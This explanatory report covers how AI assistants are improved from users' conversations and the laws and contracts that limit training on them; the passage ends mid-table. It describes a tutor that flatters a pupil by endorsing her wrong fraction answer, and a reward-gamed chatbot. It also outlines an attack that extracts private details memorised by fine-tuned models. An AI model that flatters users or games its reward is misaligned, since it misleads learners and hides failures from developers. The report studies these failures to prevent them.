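# Aligning deployed AI assistants when their users' conversations cannot be used for training

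## How an assistant is normally improved from its users' conversations

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining on a very large amount of text. A later phase, post-training, shapes its behaviour, including how it follows instructions, what it refuses, and whether it corrects people who are wrong. Aligning the assistant means making that behaviour match what the developer intends and what users need. Some of this work can only happen after release, because people bring problems to an assistant that nobody thought to test. So developers study real use and train the next version on what they learn. In schools, health care and much of business, they often can't do that training because a law or a contract clause (a no-training rule, for short) forbids them to train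 a model on a customer's conversations. How much they lose depends on what they normally get from those conversations.

Take a tutoring assistant in a school. A pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. The tutor points out, correctly, that she has added the tops and the bottoms separately, and suggests finding a common denominator. She writes back that her notes say she's right. The tutor replies that 2/5 is correct after all and congratulates her on her careful work. (The answer is 5/6.)

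This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It differs from an ordinary mistake because the tutor had the right answer and gave it up. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same distinction in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. In their account, a tutor may be warm, hedge, and follow the teacher's notation, but it fails when pressure from the student leads it to endorse or blur a misconception it should correct. One kind of pressure they test is an appeal to the student's notes.

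The developer would have trouble finding out about this. The pupil is pleased and the teacher wasn't watching, so neither has a reason to complain, and the server recorded a normal reply.

### Finding the failure

The developer starts by sampling conversations and reading them, or by having another model read them. A random sample shows roughly how common a problem is, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the tutor gives in in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Developers therefore also search for conversations that look suspicious, relying on production feedback, meaning everything they can learn from real use of the assistant, including conversations, ratings and usage records.

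Explicit feedback is a rating or report that the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-down. It is easy to interpret but very scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users left heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The paper calls these reactions "implicit", but this report counts them as explicit because users choose to give them.

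Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from what the user says or does next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the examples of asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. A second message may be a complaint about the first answer or just the next step of the task. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on personalising models from chat histories, acknowledges this ambiguity in its assumptions.

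In the fractions case both kinds of feedback would mislead, because the pupil might leave a thumbs-up and her next message would probably be cheerful. The useful evidence is in the usage records. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), a paper about Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, defines next-item correctness as the percentage of students who get the next item right, among those who use the tutor during an exercise and then attempt another item in the same exercise and session. A pupil who has just been told that 2/5 is correct will probably get the next fraction problem wrong.

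### From preferences to a reward model

Once the developer has found the failure, they need some signal of what a better reply looks like to train the model. They usually take the conversation up to the pupil's protest, have the model write two replies, and ask a judge which is better. As Lambert explains, people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The judge can be a paid annotator with written instructions, a user who sees two answers side by side in the app, or another model. Paid judgments are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000), and they go out of date quickly because comparisons work best on replies from the current model or a closely related one. Users' judgments cost the developer almost nothing, but Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote the prompt should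 also label the replies, given the risk of sycophancy. For example, a pupil who believes the answer is 2/5 is badly placed to judge between a reply that corrects them and one that compliments them.

The developer then fits a reward model, a model that scores responses, to the collected choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

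Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the reply the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a judge who has seen $x$ prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives reply $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability, with $e \approx 2.718$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for $y_c$ gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

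Fitting the reward model means choosing $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$ over all the recorded choices. Suppose the reward model scores the correction two points above the compliment. If the judge also chose the correction, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If the judge chose the compliment, the loss is about 2.13 and training moves the scores towards the judge's choice. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no judge has seen. Because the formula has no term for truth, the scores estimate what judges choose, and accuracy affects them only as far as the judges care about it and can recognise it.

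### Reinforcement learning

Next the developer trains the assistant itself towards high-scoring replies. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights (its internal parameters) to make high-scoring replies more likely. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

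Here $\pi$ is the assistant being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is all of those probabilities for conversation $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of conversations used as prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ means "average over", and $\sim$ means "drawn from". So the first term is the average score of the assistant's own replies, and $\max_\pi$ means choosing the assistant that makes the whole expression largest.

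The second term penalises differences from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over replies $y$ from the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model gives high probability to replies that were improbable under the starting model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

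That price matters a great deal. The best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained assistant and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give two replies and one scores a point higher, the trained assistant gives the higher-scoring reply about 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$.

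Developers use a drift penalty because a reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimisation exploits its errors. Lambert writes that the score typically keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. When Han and colleagues gave too much weight to predicted hearts, their model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", even though their training included a drift penalty. Developers also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company weighs.

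Some newer methods skip both the ratings and the reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on the user's next message. In their example a user asks whether water is wet, YES or NO only; the assistant answers yes and then adds a needless clause; the user objects. The method shows the same model the objection in advance and checks how the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original reply changes:

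$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In this formula $o$ is the user's follow-up, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely, so the model becomes less likely to write the needless clause. Training this way on 14,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 85.0.

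Those gains are real but small, and other evidence on follow-ups is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The fractions case suggests one way using that content could go wrong. If the model is shown in advance that the pupil's notes say 2/5, it may well become more likely to agree, and training would then penalize the tutor's correct first reply.

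### Testing, release and watching

Before release, the developer runs the new version offline on a fixed set of prompts and compares its replies with the old version's. Developers often build these sets from known failures, which makes them sensitive but unrepresentative. The sets in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) focus on cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't reflect average traffic. Offline scores can still predict live behaviour well. Han and colleagues averaged their reward model's scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for ten versions of Meta's assistant, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users got each version. They caution that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict. OpenAI staff also talk to each candidate version to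 catch problems that the metrics don't capture.

The developer then runs an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one. For its tutor Khanmigo, Khan Academy mostly randomises conversation threads instead of students, so the same student can get both versions. *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* reports about 20 such tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million threads. Khan Academy adopts a change if the estimated chance of improvement exceeds 95% and no guardrail measure, such as mathematical errors or giving the answer away, gets worse. A test like this might catch the flattering tutor if it measured next-item correctness, but thumbs-up counts would probably favour the flattery.

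After release, the developer keeps monitoring the assistant and uses what it observes as the next sample. It can also withdraw the update, as OpenAI did with an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The whole loop can take months or hours. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* (March 2026) describes using interactions with its code editor to produce a new version of the company's coding model as often as every five hours.

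OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how OpenAI used most of the cycle to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI took conversations representative of real traffic, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used that score, rather than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a reward in training. On the offline test, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. OpenAI still relied on real use to make the training conversations representative and to check the result.

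### Four uses of the same conversation

The cycle draws on a conversation in four different ways, and a rule may forbid one while allowing another.

| Use | What the developer does with the conversation | What can change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | Trains a model on it, or on judgments about it | How the model behaves for every later user |
| Evaluating a model | Scores the replies in it, or replays part of it to a new version | Whether a version goes out |
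| Debugging a product | Reads it to work out why a reply went wrong | Instructions, background information, tools and other software around the model |
| Monitoring for harm | Scans it for danger or abuse | What happens to this user: a warning, a block, a message to an adult |

Debugging can improve an assistant a good deal without retraining a model. Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a summary of each student's recent right and wrong answers, and next-item correctness rose by 3.4% across 608,000 threads. In another test, it told the component that checks the mathematics to look only at the work the student had already done, which halved the rate at which the tutor gave answers away. Monitoring, by contrast, serves the person in the conversation. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2024 talk about Khanmigo, inappropriate conversations trigger a notification to the teacher.

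Company terms often cover only training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated 13 March 2026), the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' conversations by default. Whether a developer may use a given conversation for evaluation, debugging or monitoring is a separate question for each use.

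The boundaries are not always clear. Han and colleagues used one reward model both to judge new versions and to train them. A team that used the reward model only as a judge would still have to train it on users' conversations first, which changes the reward model's weights but not the assistant's. Similarly, an engineer fixing a bug might read the fractions transcript, see why the tutor gave in, and write a new training example with different numbers and a different excuse. None of the pupil's words would go into the model, but the engineer would not have known what to write without her conversation.

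## What law and contracts forbid in schools, health care and business

Suppose the tutor's developer has found the fractions conversation and wants to train on it. Whether it may do so depends largely on who has to agree. If only the school's contract forbids it, the school can agree to change the contract. If a statute forbids it, the school's agreement may not be enough, and the developer may need a parent's consent or have no lawful way to use the conversation. Many customers are protected by both a contract and a statute.

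Most of the statutes are older than AI assistants and don't mention them. These laws restrict how a company may use information it receives in order to do a job for someone else, and training a general model is usually not part of that job.

### Schools

The main American law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to schools and colleges that take money from the US Department of Education. Schools normally need written consent from a parent (or from a student who is 18 or in college) before they give an outsider personally identifiable information from the student's records. Getting consent for every piece of software would be impractical, so schools rely on an exception for "school officials". Under the department's regulations, a company can count as a school official if it does work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff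 and the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records. The company may use the information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it.

The fractions transcript is probably an education record, because it relates directly to a pupil and the company keeps it on the school's behalf. The company can use it to run and repair the tutor. Training a general model for sale to other customers is hard to describe as tutoring this school's pupils, though the company has a better case for training a model that only this school uses. The regulations don't mention AI training, so in practice whether it is allowed usually depends on the contract. Several educators told Axios that institutions could technically allow training on student work but were unlikely to.

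FERPA doesn't protect information that no longer identifies anyone. A school or company may release records without consent once it has removed all personally identifiable information and reasonably determined that nobody could identify a student, even by combining several releases with other available facts. In 2014 guidance on online services, the department added that a provider may use metadata for other purposes once it has removed all direct and indirect identifiers, unless its agreement with the school forbids this.

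The school-official exception belongs to the school, so a teacher can't invoke it alone. This caused some confusion over Claude for Teachers, a free assistant that Anthropic launched for American schoolteachers in July 2026. As Sparks reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026), Anthropic first pledged to align its data protections with FERPA, then clarified in August that teachers who upload students' work might still breach the law without their district's approval. On its help page, *Claude for Teachers*, Anthropic now tells individual teachers without that approval to leave out identifiable student information.

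A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), protects children under 13 and binds the online service directly. A service aimed at children generally needs verifiable consent from a parent before it collects their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company must now let a parent accept the service without accepting disclosures to third parties, unless those disclosures are integral to the service. The FTC stated when it published the amendment that disclosing children's information to train or develop AI is not integral, so a company needs separate parental consent to do so.

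That statement concerns data passed to third parties. A company that trains its own model on data it collected faces a limit on retention instead. It may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose of collection, and never indefinitely. The FTC applied an earlier version of this limit to Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said COPPA didn't allow companies to keep children's data forever for any reason, and certainly not to train algorithms.

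Schools can often give COPPA consent on parents' behalf, but the FTC accepts this only when the company uses the data for the educational service and for no unrelated commercial purpose. A school can therefore authorise an AI tutor, but not the use of children's conversations in an unrelated product. In 2024 the FTC proposed to write school consent into the COPPA rule and to include "improving" the authorised service among the permitted uses. It left the proposal out of the 2025 amendment because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA.

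California has gone further with AB 1159, which explicitly restricts AI training and which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), forbids the operator of a school service to knowingly use pupils' covered information to train generative AI or develop any other AI system. Covered information means personally identifiable material that pupils, parents or schools provide or that the service gathers. The ban has no exception for consent. The school provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027, the default date for Californian laws signed this year, and parallel rules for colleges start on 1 July 2027.

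According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's definition of "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer. Under this definition, a developer that replays pupils' conversations to choose between two versions of its model may be training it, even though no weights change.

Under another subdivision of the same law, however, the list of bans does not prohibit an operator from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. Read literally, this would let a tutoring company train its own tutor on pupils' conversations, and the new ban would have very little effect. A court would probably look for a reading that leaves the ban some effect, for example that the company may use conversations to fix the surrounding software but not to train the model, although the text doesn't make that distinction.

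Companies can also still use de-identified data in California. An analysis for the California Assembly said an earlier draft of the bill aimed to let companies train generative AI only on de-identified data. *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026), from the bill's sponsor, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, likewise describes a ban on using identifiable data. The requirements for de-identified data are strict, though. The information must not be reasonably linkable to a person, a household or even a school. The company must publicly commit not to re-identify it, bind anyone who receives it to the same terms, and let the school review the de-identification process before using the data. If the school reviews the process and doesn't find it good enough, the company can't use the data.

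Under AB 1159, a pupil who has actually suffered harm can sue, which FERPA doesn't allow. This could matter a good deal, since Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts only one public enforcement action in the decade since California's earlier student privacy rules began. But AB 1159 doesn't cover general-audience services not designed or marketed for schools, so it doesn't protect a pupil who takes the same fractions problem to a consumer chatbot at home.

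### Health care

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle identifiable health information for them ("business associates"). Before a hospital gives patients' messages to an AI developer, the two must sign a business associate contract. The developer may then use the messages only as the contract permits or the law requires.

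A hospital's contract with the developer can't authorise a use of patient information that would be unlawful for the hospital itself, with limited exceptions such as the developer's own management and administration. The hospital may use patient information for its "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of its care. It could therefore probably ask the developer to test or even adjust a model on its patients' messages for the hospital's own use. Training a general product for sale to other hospitals isn't part of those operations and would normally need each patient's written authorisation.

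De-identification is the main way round. Once information meets HIPAA's standard, the privacy rule no longer applies and the developer can train on it. There are two methods:

- **Safe harbour.** The company removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic detail below the level of a state and all dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
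- **Expert determination.** A qualified expert concludes, and documents, that the risk of identification is very small.

Neither method suits free conversation very well. A patient who writes that she collapsed while conducting the opening night of her own opera has given no name, date or place, but a local newspaper may have covered the event, which could identify her. The developer also needs the hospital's permission, because under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a business associate may de-identify records only to the extent that its contract authorises this. The hospital can therefore refuse to let patients' messages be de-identified for training, or agree without asking the patients.

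HIPAA doesn't apply if the same patient describes her collapse to a consumer chatbot that isn't operated for a provider or insurer. The company's terms and other privacy laws govern that conversation.

### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in every sector. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. When a school or business buys an assistant, it is usually the controller and the AI developer is usually the processor.

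Two GDPR rules limit training on users' conversations. Article 5 bars anyone who collects personal data for one purpose from later using it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the likely consequences for the people concerned. Article 28 requires a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

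A developer that decides on its own to train on a school's conversations goes beyond the school's instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR then treats it as a controller for that training, so it needs its own legal basis and must explain the training to pupils itself. The school's permission isn't enough, because the school also needs a legal basis for sharing the data for a new purpose. Health information needs a further justification under Article 9. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but replacing names with codes doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the developer can still work out who wrote it.

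The GDPR doesn't forbid AI training outright. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developers may sometimes rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

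In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. The article would state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with safeguards and an unconditional right for people to object. It has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they may change it first. Even as drafted, it would still require processors, such as companies that handle conversations for a school or a hospital, to follow their customers' instructions, so it would help companies that collect conversations directly from consumers much more.

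### Business and government contracts

A business's conversations often contain little personal data. The company may care more about source code, prices or plans, which privacy statutes mostly don't protect. The bar on training then comes from the contract. OpenAI excludes business data from training by default, both in its programming interface (API) and in its workplace versions of ChatGPT, unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes a similar default for its commercial products, with exceptions for material that customers report through feedback buttons or share through a partner programme.

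The customer can waive these promises, and the developer may also be able to change them. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover primary and secondary schools, the company "may not train models on Customer Content", but it can generally update the terms on 30 days' notice. For public schools, however, both sides must agree to any material change during the current order.

The data agreement attached to those terms shows which uses of data a no-training clause typically still allows. Anthropic may process customer data to verify or maintain the quality, security and integrity of the service, and to debug errors that impair its "existing intended functionality". Checking whether a model still corrects wrong fractions seems to fit the first purpose, and finding out why it stopped seems to fit the second. Building a better tutor than the one the school bought is harder to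 fit into either. The agreement also excludes de-identified data from its definition of student data, but the training clause covers all "Customer Content" and doesn't mention de-identification, so the terms don't settle whether a de-identified transcript is still Customer Content.

The US federal government asks for similar protection when it buys AI. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write contracts that permanently ban using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum applies to solicitations from about the start of October 2025. It does not prohibit a developer from training a model for the agency alone. Anthropic's contract terms for federal buyers contain the same sentence against training on customer content as its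 school terms.

### The school standard of September 2026

School districts have also been writing their own no-training clauses. In a June 2026 Colorado data agreement, Wilson Language (2026) accepted an added sentence that bars it from using student data to train AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.9 million members, wanted a common text that any district could adopt.

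The result is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract between the academy and each AI company that signs. The academy, which the AFT founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, trains teachers to use AI. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026. Anthropic followed with an agreement that took effect on 10 November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). AFT president Randi Weingarten told Fortune (2026) in September that OpenAI had also said it was willing to sign, but neither OpenAI nor any other developer appears to have done so by early December.

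The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same definitions and opening ban as its agreement with Microsoft. The more detailed provisions discussed here, including the safety exception and the remedies, come from the Microsoft agreement.

**The training ban.** "Covered Data" includes prompts, replies, metadata and anything else directly related to an identifiable student, along with data from teachers and administrators. A company may not use it to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The ban covers the fractions transcript, and because it also lists "behavioral signals", it covers the pupil's thumbs-up. Many no-training clauses don't forbid benchmarking, but this one does, so a developer can't put the transcript in a test set to check whether the next version still gives in, even if no weights change.

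The definition of training includes any use of data to alter a model's "behaviors" as well as its weights. An engineer who reads the transcript and rewrites the tutor's instructions changes how the tutor behaves without changing the model itself. Another clause forbids using Covered Data for product development or for any purpose other than delivering the contracted service. Fixing the tutor for this school seems to count as delivering the service, but using what the engineer learned to improve the product for every school looks much more doubtful.

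**De-identified data.** Under FERPA, HIPAA and the new California law, a developer can avoid most restrictions by properly de-identifying the data. The National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft rejected this exception for training. Their agreement's ban covers de-identified, aggregated and transformed data ("De-identification is not a loophole"), as well as data the company collected before signing, and it continues indefinitely after the agreement ends.

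**Synthetic data.** A company may train on synthetic data only if nobody created it from, seeded it with or tuned it on Covered Data, and nobody could reasonably trace it back to Covered Data. On a plain reading, the developer can't train on the example the engineer wrote after reading the fractions transcript, because the pupil's conversation was its source. An engineer who had never seen her conversation could write an identical example and use it freely, so an auditor would need a record of where each synthetic example came from.

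The standard excludes de-identified technical and operational data, which it calls telemetry, from Covered Data. The company may use telemetry for security, debugging, monitoring overall performance and improving the product, but not "directly or indirectly" to train a generative model. Crash counts and response times clearly qualify as telemetry. Next-item correctness, the measure most likely to expose the flattering tutor, is less certain to qualify, because it begins as pupils' right and wrong answers, which are student data. The standard also rules out using telemetry for "behavioral inference". If a developer treated average correctness as telemetry and used it to choose between two trained versions, a school could argue that this was indirect training, and the standard's text doesn't settle whether it was.

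Under the safety exception, the company may process Covered Data when reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users or threats to security. Examples in the text include self-harm, grooming, threats of violence and bullying. The company must use the minimum data necessary, keep it only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires, and keep auditable records of what it did. It may not reuse the data for personalisation, advertising or general model improvement. In a dispute, the company must prove that it met these conditions.

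Within those limits, some training is possible. The company may use the data to evaluate or improve a specific safeguard, such as a safety classifier, which is a model that sorts messages by whether they look dangerous. The safeguard may be part of a larger model that does other work, as long as the company uses the data only for safety.

A developer could probably use this exception to correct a sycophantic tutor that praises a pupil's plan to hurt herself, but probably not one that accepts her wrong answer of 2/5. Kasneci and Kasneci call sycophancy an educational safety risk, and the standard's list of harms is not exhaustive. But all the listed harms are far more serious than a wrong answer about fractions, and the parties agreed to interpret the exception narrowly.

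The standard also requires companies to do testing that the ban makes harder, because they can't do it by benchmarking their models on the conversations of the pupils they serve. They must run regular fairness tests across different groups of students and publish known failure modes. If a tool works materially worse for groups such as students with disabilities or English learners, they must disclose this and plan a fix. They must also fund an independent study of equity and accessibility, which may use public or licensed datasets, properly authorised research, privacy-protected aggregate findings and wholly synthetic data.

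The standard covers products designed and marketed mainly for education that a school uses under an agreement with the AI company. It excludes general office, search and collaboration products, even when a school licenses them. A tutoring product that another company builds on Microsoft's or Anthropic's model also appears to fall outside the standard, because the school's agreement is with the product's developer. Anthropic has signed the standard, but Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so the company's commitment currently covers teachers' conversations and whatever they enter about pupils.

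The two companies also differ in whether districts must opt in. Microsoft's protections apply only if a district chooses to add them. According to the company's fact sheet *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any American district can add them to a new or existing agreement from 1 November 2026 without renegotiating it. Anthropic's standard applies automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to an AFT statement relayed in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026).

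**Enforcement.** Once a district's contract includes the terms, the district can sue for damages or end the contract after a serious breach that the company fails to fix. The academy can also revoke a company's participation and announce it publicly, though normally only after giving the company time to fix the problem. Either the district or the academy can go to court immediately to stop prohibited training. On request, a senior officer of the company must sign an annual statement that it did no prohibited training and that no "data, learnings, or model improvements" passed from its safety systems into other products.

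These terms are contractual, so a district can decline to adopt the standard or negotiate different terms, within whatever limits FERPA, COPPA and state law impose. The agreement runs for two years unless the parties renew it, and a company can leave on 60 days' notice, but the training ban still applies to data it has already received. Some of the standard's other limits don't apply if the school approves in writing, but the training ban has no such exception.

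### The rules and the four uses

As of early December 2026, the rules affect the four uses of a conversation as follows. Where the rules don't settle a point, the entry gives the more likely reading.

| Sector and rule | Changing weights | Evaluating a model | Debugging a product | Monitoring for harm | Who can lift the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US schools: FERPA (statute) | Not for a general model; arguable for the school's own tutor | For the school's service | For the school's service | For the school's service | A parent, or a student who is 18 or in college |
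| Children under 13: COPPA (statute) | Disclosure to a third party for AI training needs separate consent | Within the purpose of collection | Within the purpose of collection | Within the purpose of collection | A parent |
| California schools: AB 1159 (statute, from January 2027) | Barred with identifiable data | Probably barred with identifiable data | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody; de-identified data is exempt |
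| Schools under the 2026 standard (contract) | Barred, except for specific safety tools | Barred, except for specific safety tools | Allowed with telemetry, or to deliver the service | Allowed under the safety exception | The district, by not adopting the standard or by agreeing other terms |
| US health care: HIPAA (statute) | Not for a general product | For the hospital's own quality work | If the hospital's contract permits | If the hospital's contract permits | The patient; the hospital can permit de-identification |
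| Europe: GDPR (statute) | Only on the customer's instructions, or with the developer's own legal basis | Same as for training | On the customer's instructions | On the customer's instructions, or where law requires it | Nobody by contract alone; each controller needs a legal basis |
| Business: default terms (contract) | Barred unless the customer opts in | Depends on the purposes in the contract | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | The customer |
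| US federal agencies: M-25-22 (policy applied by contract) | Barred for public or commercial models with non-public data | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The agency |

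## The case for a complete ban on training with customer conversations

Most current rules leave developers some way to train on conversations, through consent, an opt-in or de-identification. Teachers' unions, some privacy advocates and some companies with secrets to protect want a ban without these exceptions, at least for their own data.

The unions make a moral case. The preamble to the National Academy for AI Instruction's school standard includes the lines "Students are not products. Teachers are not beta testers." In an AFT press release, Randi Weingarten called anything less than legally enforceable provisions "simply a wish list". Supporters base their arguments on consent, purpose, memorisation and trust. These arguments justify bans of quite different scope, and only the one about memorisation depends much on whether the text identifies anyone.

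### Consent

A pupil whose teacher sets homework in an AI tutor can't easily decline to use it, and neither can a nurse whose hospital has moved its paperwork into an assistant. When people have to use a tool, their use of it doesn't show that they agreed to anything else, and a box they must tick before starting their homework isn't much better evidence of agreement. The AAUP, which represents American university professors, expects AI and other education technology to become far more entrenched in higher education, which would make refusing even harder.

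A school can sometimes consent for its pupils, but it also wants a good, cheap tutor and may not weigh a child's privacy as her parents would. The FTC acted on a similar worry in 2023 when it banned Edmodo, an online classroom platform, from using schools as intermediaries for parental consent. Teachers can't always protect pupils' privacy themselves, because they often have no way of knowing whether what they upload will train a model, as Sparks reports.

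This argument also covers de-identified transcripts, because removing names doesn't give pupils a chance to refuse. On its own, though, it would also rule out marking pupils' essays, which they can't refuse either. Few people object to marking, because it is part of teaching. Supporters therefore need a further claim about which compulsory uses are acceptable. The argument would also be much weaker if pupils could refuse without being disadvantaged.

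### Purpose

Supporters of a complete ban also argue that information given for teaching or care should be used only for that teaching or care. A pupil writes 2/5 to get help with fractions, and a patient describes a rash to get it treated. On this view, using the pupil's answer to build a better tutor to sell to other schools serves a different purpose, however useful the tutor might be. FERPA, HIPAA and the GDPR already contain versions of this idea.

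Removing the pupil's name from the transcript doesn't change what the company uses it for. The purpose argument therefore also covers de-identified text and synthetic examples that an engineer writes after reading the pupil's conversation. A ban based on this argument would be much broader than a ban on training with identifiable text.

But the argument from purpose permits some learning. Checking whether this school's tutor still accepts 2/5 serves the pupil's own purpose, and so, arguably, does training a model that only her school uses. The school standard forbids both. Purpose alone can't justify that, so supporters also have to argue that nobody outside the company could tell a permitted test from a forbidden one.

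### Memorisation

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this to learn private facts about a particular person.

Furukawa and Oprea started with medical and legal questions that people had posted on Reddit. They used a language model to extend each question into a longer conversation in which an invented person asks for help with, for example, an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on this small, specialised set of conversations. Because the email addresses, cities and dates of birth were invented, a model could only have learned who they belonged to from the fine-tuning.

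The attacker gives the model a prompt that names the person and ranks the possible completions. A model may favour a big city for everybody, so for cities and dates the attack scores each candidate $c$ by how much the person's name raises its probability:

$$s(c) = \log P(c \mid \text{prompt naming the person}) - \log P(c \mid \text{generic prompt})$$

If the model gives Chicago a probability of 4% with or without the name, Chicago scores zero. If the name raises Boise's probability from 0.05% to 0.5%, Boise scores about 2.3 and moves up the list.

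The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right answer in the medical conversations, when the attacker knew only the person's name.

| Model | Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
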